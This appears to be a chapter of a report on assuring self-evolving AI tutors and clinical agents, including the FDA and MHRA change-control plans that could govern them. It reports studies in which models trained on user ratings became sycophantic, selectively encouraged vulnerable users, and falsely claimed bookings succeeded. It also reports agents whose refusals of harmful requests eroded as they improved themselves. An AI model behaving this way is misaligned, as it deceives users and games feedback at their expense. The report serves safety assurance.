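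*REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutor a shared memory of teaching strategies. After a lesson, one language model describes the pupil's difficulty and mood at each turn. Another scores the tutor's reply on five criteria, including whether it guided the pupil step by step and whether it found the real misconception. If the score is low, a third model writes a better reply, which has to pass a second scoring. The software then removes the numbers and variables of the particular problem and stores the rest as general advice. In later lessons the tutor retrieves the advice that best matches the pupil's difficulty. Each entry's usefulness score is a moving average of the grades the tutor earned when using it, and the software deletes entries that score badly.

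In tests with simulated pupils on 300 primary-school arithmetic problems, the memory raised the average grade for teaching dialogue from 80.6 to 82.8 with one language model and from 89.7 to 93.3 with another. The same kind of AI scoring produced these grades and decides what enters the memory, so the tutor may partly have learned to produce dialogue that the scoring favours. Zhou and colleagues added checks with other models and some human verification, but even perfect grading of the dialogue would not show that anyone had learned arithmetic.

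Removing the details of a problem makes advice reusable by deliberately widening its scope. "Show the next step when a pupil is frustrated" may have been right for one child halfway through a long calculation. Once stored in the agent's memory, it would apply to any frustrated pupil, including one who was about to work out the answer alone.

Other designs have similar evidence. *CogEvo-Edu* (2025), a tutor for digital signal processing, corrects its own student profiles and adapts its teaching. A panel of three AI judges gave it an average score of 9.23, against 5.32 for a plain language model. In *AgentSchool* (2026), a teacher agent records which kinds of support seemed to work in simulated lessons and uses the record to plan later ones. Its simulated pupils can acquire knowledge and misconceptions, which makes them more useful than fixed characters. But the teacher may learn methods that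 work on simulated pupils and not on real ones, a problem it shares with agents trained on Agent Hospital's simulated patients.

### Fast signals and slow learning

The learning signal is the main hazard in a self-evolving tutor because the signals that arrive quickly are poor evidence of learning, and good evidence arrives late. A tutor can also raise some quick signals without helping pupils learn. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated pupils in which training a tutor to increase the immediate solving rate made it give away more solutions. The next section covers the problems with rewards based on pupils' ratings.

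Signals that arrive later are noisier, even within one session. In the CK-12 data, the choice of help made a statistically detectable difference to second attempts for 70.5% of questions, but to end-of-session ability for only 11%. Going by the average figures for biology, telling the best help from the worst would take nine or ten times as many pupils using end-of-session ability as it would using second attempts. A test a month later would probably need even more pupils, because they will have had other lessons in between.

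Counting completed problems can miss differences in learning. Chung and colleagues tested their Python tutor for five months in ten Taipei high schools. Half the pupils got problems chosen for them individually, and the other half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same chatbot and completed almost the same number of problems, but the pupils with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part. All the participants had volunteered, as The Hechinger Report points out, so less willing pupils might gain less.

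*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils, who were tested again a week later. During practice, pupils with AI support progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. If a tutor had been rewarded for the number of questions attempted, giving that support would have lowered its reward.

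In Taipei, the exam was a check on the system and was not part of its reward. That seems a sensible way to use evidence that arrives late. The tutor can adapt to quick signals during the course, and the exam then shows whether adapting to them helped pupils learn.

### Two trials of tutors that did not change

The clearest evidence that practice scores can mislead comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions held there in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised and took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three practice conditions. Some classes had only books and notes, some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's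 prompt included the correct solutions, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the average for books and notes plus the estimated effect of the tutor. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. A bandit that learned from practice scores would have recorded GPT Tutor as a large success and ranked it first, with GPT Base second and books and notes last, even though neither tutor detectably improved exam scores and GPT Base lowered them.

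Pupils' own reports would not have revealed the harm, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pupils who relied on the tool for solutions, and less to its wrong answers, though GPT-4 was right only about half the time when asked directly. Newer models make fewer errors, but pupils would still be tempted to copy from them. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show what pupils remembered weeks later.

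The other trial, of a supervised tutor, is more encouraging. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. The 165 pupils came from five British schools and were aged 13 to 15, about the same age as the algebra tutor's pupils. Seventeen human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted before a pupil could see it. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

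After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the advantage is likely but unproven. The companies were evaluating their own product, and the LearnLM Team acknowledges that the design could not measure its cumulative effect. The results also reflect the work of the tutors who supervised LearnLM. When they edited a draft, it was most often to change the pace before a pupil lost patience with more questions.

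Developers might be tempted to train an AI tutor on those edits, because they come from experts and arrive within seconds. The AI tutor might become better at judging when to stop, but it might also learn to ask fewer questions in general, and the human tutors had singled out LearnLM's questions as its main strength. The trial can't show whether either would happen, because LearnLM did not learn from the edits and received no information about earlier sessions. Some of the human tutors, however, said they had picked up new ways of teaching from its drafts, and they may have used them in the sessions they taught alone.

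Neither trial shows whether a good tutor stays good as it revises itself. In Turkey, the two AI tutors used the same model and chat window, so the difference in results came from their prompts. A tutor that can edit its own prompt could therefore lose its safeguards without any change to the model. Revising GPT Tutor to raise practice scores would not have turned it into GPT Base, because students scored higher in practice with GPT Tutor. But they might have scored higher still with a version that kept the correct solutions in its prompt and dropped the instruction to withhold them, and nobody tested how that version would affect exam scores.

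Frequent updates would also make a trial like this hard to interpret, as they did with EvoClinician's average score. Chung and colleagues calibrated their system on a pilot study before the course began, so the final exam tested one design. If the algebra tutor revised its strategies every night, a pupil on a five-month course would use about 150 versions.

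## How behaviour has gone wrong after release

A system can go wrong after release without rewriting itself. People made the changes in two well-known failures, one involving an eating-disorder chatbot called Tessa and the other an update to ChatGPT. The evidence on agents that do rewrite themselves comes from experiments.

### Tessa: a tested script and an untested upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered the chatbot Tessa for free since February 2022, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. Psychologists had written all its replies in advance because they thought AI was not ready for people at risk of an eating disorder. They had also tested it, and the Becker's Behavioral Health article *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* mentions a randomised trial with 700 women.

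Later in 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, installed what its founder Michiel Rauws calls a "systems upgrade". WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature built on generative AI, which composes new replies. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says nobody told the charity and that it would have refused. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she describes an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

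The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation, had screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy" snack such as crisps. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it belonged to the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, says her team never wrote it. In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to tell her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she needed. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

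The generative feature probably caused the advice Maxwell received, though neither NEDA nor Cass has published a technical account. Only Cass certainly knew about the upgrade. Fitzsimmons-Craft told the Houston Herald that she didn't know how weight-loss advice had got into the program. NEDA could have investigated seven months earlier, after Ostroff's complaint. Comparing the running program with the one in the trial would have revealed either the new feature or, if Rauws is right about the snacks, a script the psychologists had not written.

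Thompson said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and NEDA had not seen anything similar, according to a VentureBeat report in the AI Incident Database. That is weak reassurance, because some may have used Tessa before the upgrade, and people worried about their weight may not recognise diet tips as a fault. Thompson also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, but Maxwell had opened with an ordinary question.

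Two controls would probably have caught the problem: a contract requiring Cass to announce any new component, and a clinician's test of the upgraded version before release. The test could have taken little effort, since a therapist named Conason got advice about cutting calories by asking what her patients might ask at the start of treatment.

The test would also have needed to include people who already had eating disorders. Tessa's program was meant to prevent eating disorders, not treat them, but in March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and expand its use of Tessa. People who were already ill were then more likely to turn to it. A prevention trial gives little evidence of how such users would fare, even with the original script.

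### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model flatter users more. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

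As with the algebra tutor's two hints, which answer gets the higher reward depends on how much weight each signal has. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank answer gets 0.86 and the flattering answer gets 0.72. If ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.74.

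OpenAI had several checks in place before release:

- Automated tests of knowledge and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that malicious users might cause, whereas here the user was the person at risk.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was its tone, and they did not name sycophancy as the problem.
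- In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version.

OpenAI released the update because of the good trial result and has since called the decision wrong. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded, so the result partly reflected that training. The company had also tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial, but the trouble may have come from combining them.

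By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have affected fewer people but would not have revealed the problem by itself, since the problem had not shown up in the small trial.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which it had not done this time. A school that used ChatGPT for tutoring in April 2025 would have had little warning that the model had changed. Its teachers could have noticed only by reading conversations, or by asking it the same few test questions every week, each with a pupil confidently defending a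 wrong answer.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The algebra tutor's bandit algorithm has the same weakness when its reward depends only on the pupil's next attempt.

### What models learned from simulated ratings

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from ratings. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, training made thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely.

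In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users to give in. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward such replies, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

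This kind of harm is hard to find with ordinary tests. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. For the algebra tutor, 2% of 900 pupils is 18. If their exam scores fell by 20 points each, the average for all pupils would fall by only 0.4 points. A teacher who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen pupils would miss all 18 more than a third of the time.

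The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but not fully in one where the chatbot booked travel and users could not see that the booking had failed. There, the model had learned to claim success when trained without the filter. The filter stopped these false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

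Williams and colleagues made these results more likely by choosing situations in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part. They repeated the finding with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They argue that the existence of a susceptible group matters more than its size. This is plausible, but the study does not show how often real patients or pupils would reward harmful advice.

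The GPT-4o update later supported one part of the finding, that ratings can push a widely used product towards agreeing with its users. OpenAI described a general change in tone and did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users, so the evidence for targeting still comes only from experiments.

Only the developer has the training conversations, which are the best place to look for this behaviour. A hospital or school can still run a simpler check by having two users with different personalities give the system the same problem, then comparing the advice.

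### Agents that change themselves

GPT-4o and Williams's models changed through training, which engineers control. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that update their own model, memory, tools or workflow, and called the harmful results "misevolution". The table gives one experiment for each type of update.

| What changed | How | Task success | Safety result | After an attempted fix |
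|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A model trained on coding problems that it set for itself | Maths problems: 64.8% to 74.4% | Safe responses to harmful requests: 64.0% to 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | A coding agent stored strategies over three rounds of work on 50 problems | Coding problems: 46% to 60% | Refusals to write malicious code: 99.4% to 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Agents turned public software projects with hidden malicious code into tools | Not measured | Refusals by the best of six models: 7.28% | 69.0% |
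| Workflow | Software searched for a better sequence of steps over 20 rounds | Coding problems: 81.6% to 93.3% | Refusals to write malicious code: 36.3% to 5.6% | 13.1% |

In every case where the table reports task success, it rose as safety fell. A selection rule based only on task success would have adopted these harmful updates, and users would have noticed an improvement. A developer who ran the same safety tests before and after each update was best placed to detect the drop in safety.

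A model can become less safe even when it trains on data that appears harmless. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that one model had generated for itself, yet its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after self-training. When they trained the original model directly on the correct solutions, the share fell even further, to 52.25%. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, so comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the decline.

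They also tested an agent that operates a computer. After self-training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tasks, up from 39.5%. Part of the increase came from greater skill. In one example, the original agent avoided a trap on a fake website only because it failed before reaching it. This matters for assurance because an agent that has avoided harm only through lack of skill can become unsafe as it improves.

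**Memory.** Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without any change to the model. The agent's stored strategies came from ordinary software repairs. However, the later prompt also included an instruction to learn from those strategies, which may have caused some of the drop.

The medical test is closer to the heart-failure clinic. The researchers told each model that an interaction succeeded if the user's satisfaction reached 90 out of 100, and gave it a memory of past cases. In that memory, sending people to the emergency department succeeded 1% of the time and reassuring them succeeded 99% of the time. In one entry, the agent had sent a patient with chest tightness to hospital. The cause was a panic attack, and the angry patient gave a score of 2. The test question came from someone who had been shot in the chest and asked whether to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and steady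 breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar memory and told the person to call emergency services.

When given biased memories, each of seven models gave unsafe answers in at least five of ten medical cases, and two did so in all ten. No model gave an unsafe answer without them. The researchers wrote the memories by hand and made them extreme, so the result shows how models respond to a badly biased memory, but not how often an agent would build one. Such a bias could realistically arise from patient feedback, because patients who went to hospital unnecessarily can complain, but those who died after false reassurance can't leave a rating.

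In another run, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its answers were stable until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got worse. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. How the conversations were scored is unclear, because the only instructions printed for the simulated customer reward a salesperson for lying about a drone. Still, if memory can fail this abruptly, a monthly check could leave patients exposed to bad answers for weeks. Checking each new memory before the agent can reuse it would be safer.

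**Tools.** Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which a tool made for the first could be reused in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended in unsafe behaviour. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment didn't compare these agents with ones that write new code each time, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

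In one example that researchers made by hand, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records intended for a commercial team, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. A privacy officer could have caught this by asking what the tool had been built for.

The agents did poorly at rejecting malicious software projects, but they had been instructed to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers added a request to assess safety, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69%, though it still accepted almost a third of the dangerous projects.

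**Workflow.** The improved workflow produced three answers and selected one, a common way to improve accuracy. The selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer could also be the most dangerous. A reviewer could find this problem only by running the complete configuration on requests it should refuse, because the diagram of steps looked harmless.

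These numbers are not error rates for clinical or teaching agents. Most of them measure responses to harmful requests, such as requests for malware, which nurses rarely make. They also depend on the set-up. The same model refused 36.3% of malicious requests at the start of one experiment and 46.3% at the start of another. The results are still relevant to clinical and teaching agents because they show that learning to do one task better can weaken behaviour that nobody is measuring. Chen and colleagues cite similar losses after harmless tasks in web-based and physical environments. Attackers can also deliberately corrupt an agent's memory, but none of the losses in refusals described here required that.

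The simplest fix for memory was to tell the agent to treat past cases as references and make its own decision. This did not reduce coding performance, but unsafe answers in the tests with biased memories fell only from 71.8% to 51.4%. None of Shao and colleagues' fixes restored safety to its starting level in the cases where they had one to compare with. An assurer can therefore treat a warning in the prompt as an extra precaution, but not as a replacement for testing or the ability to restore an earlier version.

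### Hazards for the two examples

A hazard list for the heart-failure agent and the algebra tutor can start from these failures. The hazards below are extrapolations, since none of the studies tested either kind of agent. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how often the hazards would occur, so a clinic or school would have to judge their likelihood and severity with its own staff.

| Hazard | Evidence | Heart-failure agent | Algebra tutor | Who could notice | Control |
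|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds a feature after testing | Deployment: Tessa | The agent starts answering patients directly, though testers saw only its proposals to staff | Open chat joins a tutor whose hints teachers had approved | The supplier; the clinic or school if the contract requires notice | Compare the running configuration with the validated version and retest if they differ |
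| Ratings reward agreement | Deployment: GPT-4o | The agent endorses a doctor's mistaken belief that a patient cannot tolerate a drug | The tutor praises wrong working by a pupil who sounds certain | Staff who read conversations | Tests with confident but mistaken users, which can block a release |
| Caution counts as failure | Experiment: Shao and colleagues | Several urgent blood tests come back normal, so the agent stops proposing them | Pupils dislike questions that check their understanding, so the tutor drops them | Staff who review missed cases | Tests that include real emergencies and misconceptions, with heavy penalties for missing them |
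| Harm falls on a few users | Simulation: Williams and colleagues | The agent omits warnings for nurses who accept proposals unread | The tutor gives full solutions only to pupils who keep asking and rate it highly | Someone who examines results for individual users | Identical cases with different user profiles |
| An improvement weakens another safeguard | Experiment: Shao and colleagues | After learning local prescribing habits, the agent accepts a request to exceed the maximum dose | After an update to its hints, the tutor completes graded homework | The maker, by repeating earlier tests | A fixed set of requests that every version must refuse |
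| The agent reuses a tool for an unsuitable task | Experiment: Shao and colleagues | A tool that removes names leaves ages and postcodes in data for outside researchers | An answer checker built for whole numbers rejects 0.5 where the key has ½ | A privacy officer or teacher | Approval of each tool for a stated use, with a new check before any other use |
| A fix moves the problem | Simulation: Williams and colleagues | A rule requires a drug warning, and the agent puts it at the end of a long message | A rule forbids full answers, and the tutor leaves only a trivial last step | Staff who read conversations after the fix | Measurement of what the fix was meant to protect, such as warnings noticed or exam results |

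## Writing the plan of permitted changes

Many of the controls in the hazard table depend on deciding in advance which parts of the agent may change. For instance, a list of requests that every version must refuse gives little protection if the agent can edit the list. Makers of medical devices can record such decisions in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a regulator approves along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

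The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to write a plan of permitted changes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Makers applying now should use the August 2025 edition, which has the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, selling a device with changes that breach it is generally illegal.

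### The three parts of a PCCP

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or oxygen level shows signs of sudden deterioration. The maker wants to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms. Its plan would contain:

- A description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. Here the false-alarm rate has to fall significantly. Sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, may drop below the original device's by no more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin.
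- A modification protocol, which explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Developers can't see the test data while they work, and the maker compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and what all of them would do together.

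A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. The maker documents smaller changes in its own quality system. A hospital that has read only the PCCP therefore doesn't have a full list of what may change, and should ask the maker for the rest.

### Automatic or manual, at every site or at one

The maker has to state whether each change is automatic or manual. The FDA calls a change automatic, or continuous learning, when software puts it into effect. A change that needs any human input, review or decision is manual. The compromise described earlier therefore counts as manual, because engineers test and release the agent's lessons in batches even though it learns all the time. The FDA will consider plans with automatic changes, but it suggests that makers set boundaries on those changes and discuss them with the agency before applying.

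The plan also has to distinguish global changes, which go to every device, from local ones, which differ between sites or patients. For each of these local changes, the maker describes the local conditions that justify it. A self-evolving agent that learns from each clinic's cases makes local changes by default. If 30 clinics used the heart-failure agent, there would soon be 30 versions, each needing its own evidence and up-to-date instructions. The maker could pool the lessons and send every clinic the same update, but then a lesson about one laboratory's damaged blood samples might reach a clinic whose samples are rarely damaged.

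Few devices seem to have a PCCP so far. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Explained*, a vendor's report, gives a second-hand, unofficial count of about 35 by mid-2024 and roughly 18 more since then. The authorised changes it mentions include retraining, adjusted thresholds and larger panels of genetic variants. These examples don't show whether any plan covers continuous learning. For a particular product, an assurer can read the public summary of the FDA's decision, where the agency recommends that makers describe the planned changes and how they will test them.

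### What a plan may not contain

By law, a device must keep the same intended use as it changes under a plan. The FDA also expects nearly all changes to stay within the approved indications, which state the condition and the patients the device is for. Some changes, it says, may be unsuitable for any plan. Its hypothetical examples show which changes a plan can cover.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
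|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting deterioration before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
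| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung, even with equal accuracy |

The ventilator example shows that listing a change isn't enough if the maker then departs from the protocol. The alarm example matters more for a self-evolving agent. The maker had retrained the model for one purpose and noticed that it could also do something useful that nobody had planned. A self-evolving agent could acquire new abilities in the same way and start using them before anyone noticed.

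### Can an agent that writes its own lessons have a plan?

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. It accepts retraining as such a change, even though nobody knows what weights the retraining will produce. The maker specifies in advance the data, the procedure and the result that the new version has to achieve. A plan could cover an agent that writes its own lessons in the same way, even though nobody knows what those lessons will be.

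The same reasoning might apply to lessons, but only partly. The alarm model does one narrow task, and testers can measure both kinds of error it makes. A lesson is free text and can affect behaviour unrelated to its subject, as happened with Shao and colleagues' coding agent. A lesson about doses would therefore need to be tested on more than dose proposals.

The impact assessment is harder still, because it has to consider how changes affect one another. If the heart-failure agent writes 40 lessons a day, it has 800 after 20 working days. These form 319,600 pairs, too many for anyone to assess individually.

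Whether an agent could meet the FDA's recommendation therefore depends on its design. An agent that reuses each free-text lesson as soon as it writes it almost certainly couldn't, because the lesson isn't tested before use. If engineers freeze a month's lessons and test the whole agent with them, the batch can count as one change. The test still covers only some of the ways the lessons might combine, but any test of a retrained model is also incomplete.

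Automatic changes are easiest to defend when the agent chooses from options that people have already written and tested, as the CK-12 algorithm does with its hints. Automatic changes to GSEM's reliability scores are somewhat harder to defend, and would be harder still if the agent could also add lessons. Engineers could limit how far each score may move and test the memory with scores at those limits, but they couldn't test every combination of scores.

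It is uncertain how the FDA would judge an agent's memory. The agency tailored many of its recommendations to machine-learning models, which made up most of the devices in the plans it had reviewed.

A maker might also restrict lessons by subject, for example to the wording of proposals, but the software then has to enforce the restriction. If a language model decides which lessons are about wording, it might accept a lesson such as "reassure the nurse that the dose can continue". A safer design would settle the drug, the dose and the date of the next blood test before letting the agent consult its lessons on wording. Warnings would need a fixed place in the proposal so that no lesson could remove them.

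### The UK's draft clause

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026), published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May, with a clause on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for software. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, an approved body, which assesses devices before they go on sale, would have to approve the maker's plan. The plan would also have to be in the device's technical documentation before the maker used it. Changes within the plan would then not trigger full recertification. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* adds that the maker would have to support these changes with quality management, risk management and data from use.

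The clause applies only to products that an approved body oversees. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) points out that this excludes Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, and general in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood or tissue and fall outside the stricter categories. The heart-failure agent could have a plan under the draft only if its class required oversight by an approved body.

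The rules are not final. The MHRA's consultation on their likely effects, *Pre market medical devices regulation* (2026), closed on 19 June, and the MHRA's programme report, updated in July, still refers to a draft.

### Three products in the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme that examines how regulation works on real AI products. In its second phase, which ended in March 2026, three of the seven products raised questions about planned changes, and these questions also apply to self-evolving agents. The evidence comes from the developers' own case studies and workshop discussions, so it shows how plans might work but not that they make patients safer.

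Safe Summarisation, from NHS England, uses a language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians, who can edit the summaries. Its PCCP covers changes to prompts, reference data, the foundation model and the monitoring settings. MHRA reports that each kind of change has defined triggers, required evidence, a traffic-light status and human sign-off. Measures such as how often the tool invents facts and how much it leaves out are used both to monitor it and to approve updates. When someone starts a planned change, the system flags the relevant measures for review and blocks the change if they miss their thresholds.

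Including the monitoring settings was wise, because anyone who can relax a threshold can get a worse version approved. The measures also need checking. The case study confirmed that a language model's grades are not enough assurance on their own, and that automated scores can't replace calibration by clinicians.

The foundation model is the most contentious item on the list. The Safe Summarisation team found that switching models could be a major or minor change, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and had a similar reasoning architecture. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records a stricter view from delegates at a February 2026 workshop, who thought that a switch to another version would probably fall outside a PCCP in most cases. Hyperscribe's scores jumped with newer models, which gives makers good reason to want such updates but also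 suggests that a new model can change a great deal at once.

Panakeia's PANProfiler Colorectal reviews tissue slides for bowel cancer. For version 1.1, Panakeia applied stricter quality criteria to the dataset and optimised the model. Performance improved over version 1.0, while the intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. The case study concluded that current rules could in principle accommodate such an update, but that makers need clearer guidance on when an improvement counts as a significant change. MHRA warns that without this guidance, some makers will resubmit everything for a small improvement, and others may release an important change with too little scrutiny.

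The draft clause would not help Panakeia, because PANProfiler is a general in vitro diagnostic. The company at least had two fixed versions to compare. The maker of a self-evolving agent might not be able to do the same unless it had saved a copy of the agent's original memory.

DeepX Health makes a tool that helps pharmacies sort skin lesions by their risk of cancer, with a clinician confirming its output. The company asked whether a PCCP could let clinicians confirm fewer outputs, in stages, while the model stayed the same. The MHRA notes that removing confirmation may still alter the device's risks, its class and the assumptions behind its approval. Workshop delegates thought reducing oversight was more likely to be a significant change, but didn't agree on how to classify it.

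Removing clinicians' review of the model's results should usually need fresh approval. Suppose the model misses 4% of cancers and clinicians catch three-quarters of those misses, so that only 1% of cancers are missed overall. Without the clinicians, the miss rate rises to 4%, even though every test of the model gives the same result.

DeepX also asked whether a plan could let it retrain the model for darker skin, using foreign or synthetic images because British images of darker skin are scarce. Delegates supported such retraining in principle if performance stayed within preset limits, but warned that synthetic images can amplify bias. The plan would also have to ensure that improving performance for one group did not worsen it for another. The same problem would arise if the maker of the heart-failure agent tried to correct what the agent had learned mostly from younger patients.

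### Ten changes to the heart-failure agent

A plan for the heart-failure agent could sort changes into three groups. Automatic changes stay within tested limits and take effect without review. Reviewed changes wait as candidate updates until they pass their tests and a named clinician signs them off. Forbidden changes fall outside the plan, so the agent may never make them, and the maker needs fresh approval before making them. Another clinic might reasonably sort some changes differently.

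| Change | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the layout a nurse prefers, out of three that people designed | Automatic | Testers can check all three, and each shows every warning |
| Note that a patient takes her tablets in the evening | Automatic | The note affects one patient, and the nurse can see and correct it |
| Remind staff about a blood test up to seven days earlier than usual | Automatic | The range is narrow, and the agent can't delay a test |
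| Add lessons about dose increases | Reviewed | A lesson from one patient may be dangerous for another |
| Merge or delete old lessons | Reviewed | A warning about a rare danger could disappear |
| Move to the supplier's next model | Reviewed | Any behaviour may change, so every test has to be repeated; a regulator may require a new application |
| Raise a maximum dose or relax the rule on high potassium | Forbidden | These limits protect patients when a lesson or a proposal is wrong |
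| Skip the nurse's confirmation for small dose changes | Forbidden | The safety evidence assumed that a nurse would check |
| Advise patients on dialysis | Forbidden | They are outside the intended purpose, and the tests included none |
| Count accepted proposals as successes | Forbidden | This would distort every later lesson, since acceptance doesn't show that a patient benefited |

The first three are probably too small for a PCCP in the FDA's sense, but the hospital should still know about them. Delegates at the MHRA workshop pointed out that a minor interface change, such as a shifted decimal point, can affect safety. The agent may therefore choose a layout but not design one.

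The agent must not decide which group a change belongs to. Access rights can enforce most of the table. The agent can fill in the field for tablet times and put lessons in a queue, but it has no permission to edit the dose limits or its own learning signal. Those permissions need testing too, because a lesson to ignore a limit could have the same effect as editing it. The software that enforces the limits should therefore check every proposal after the agent has written it.

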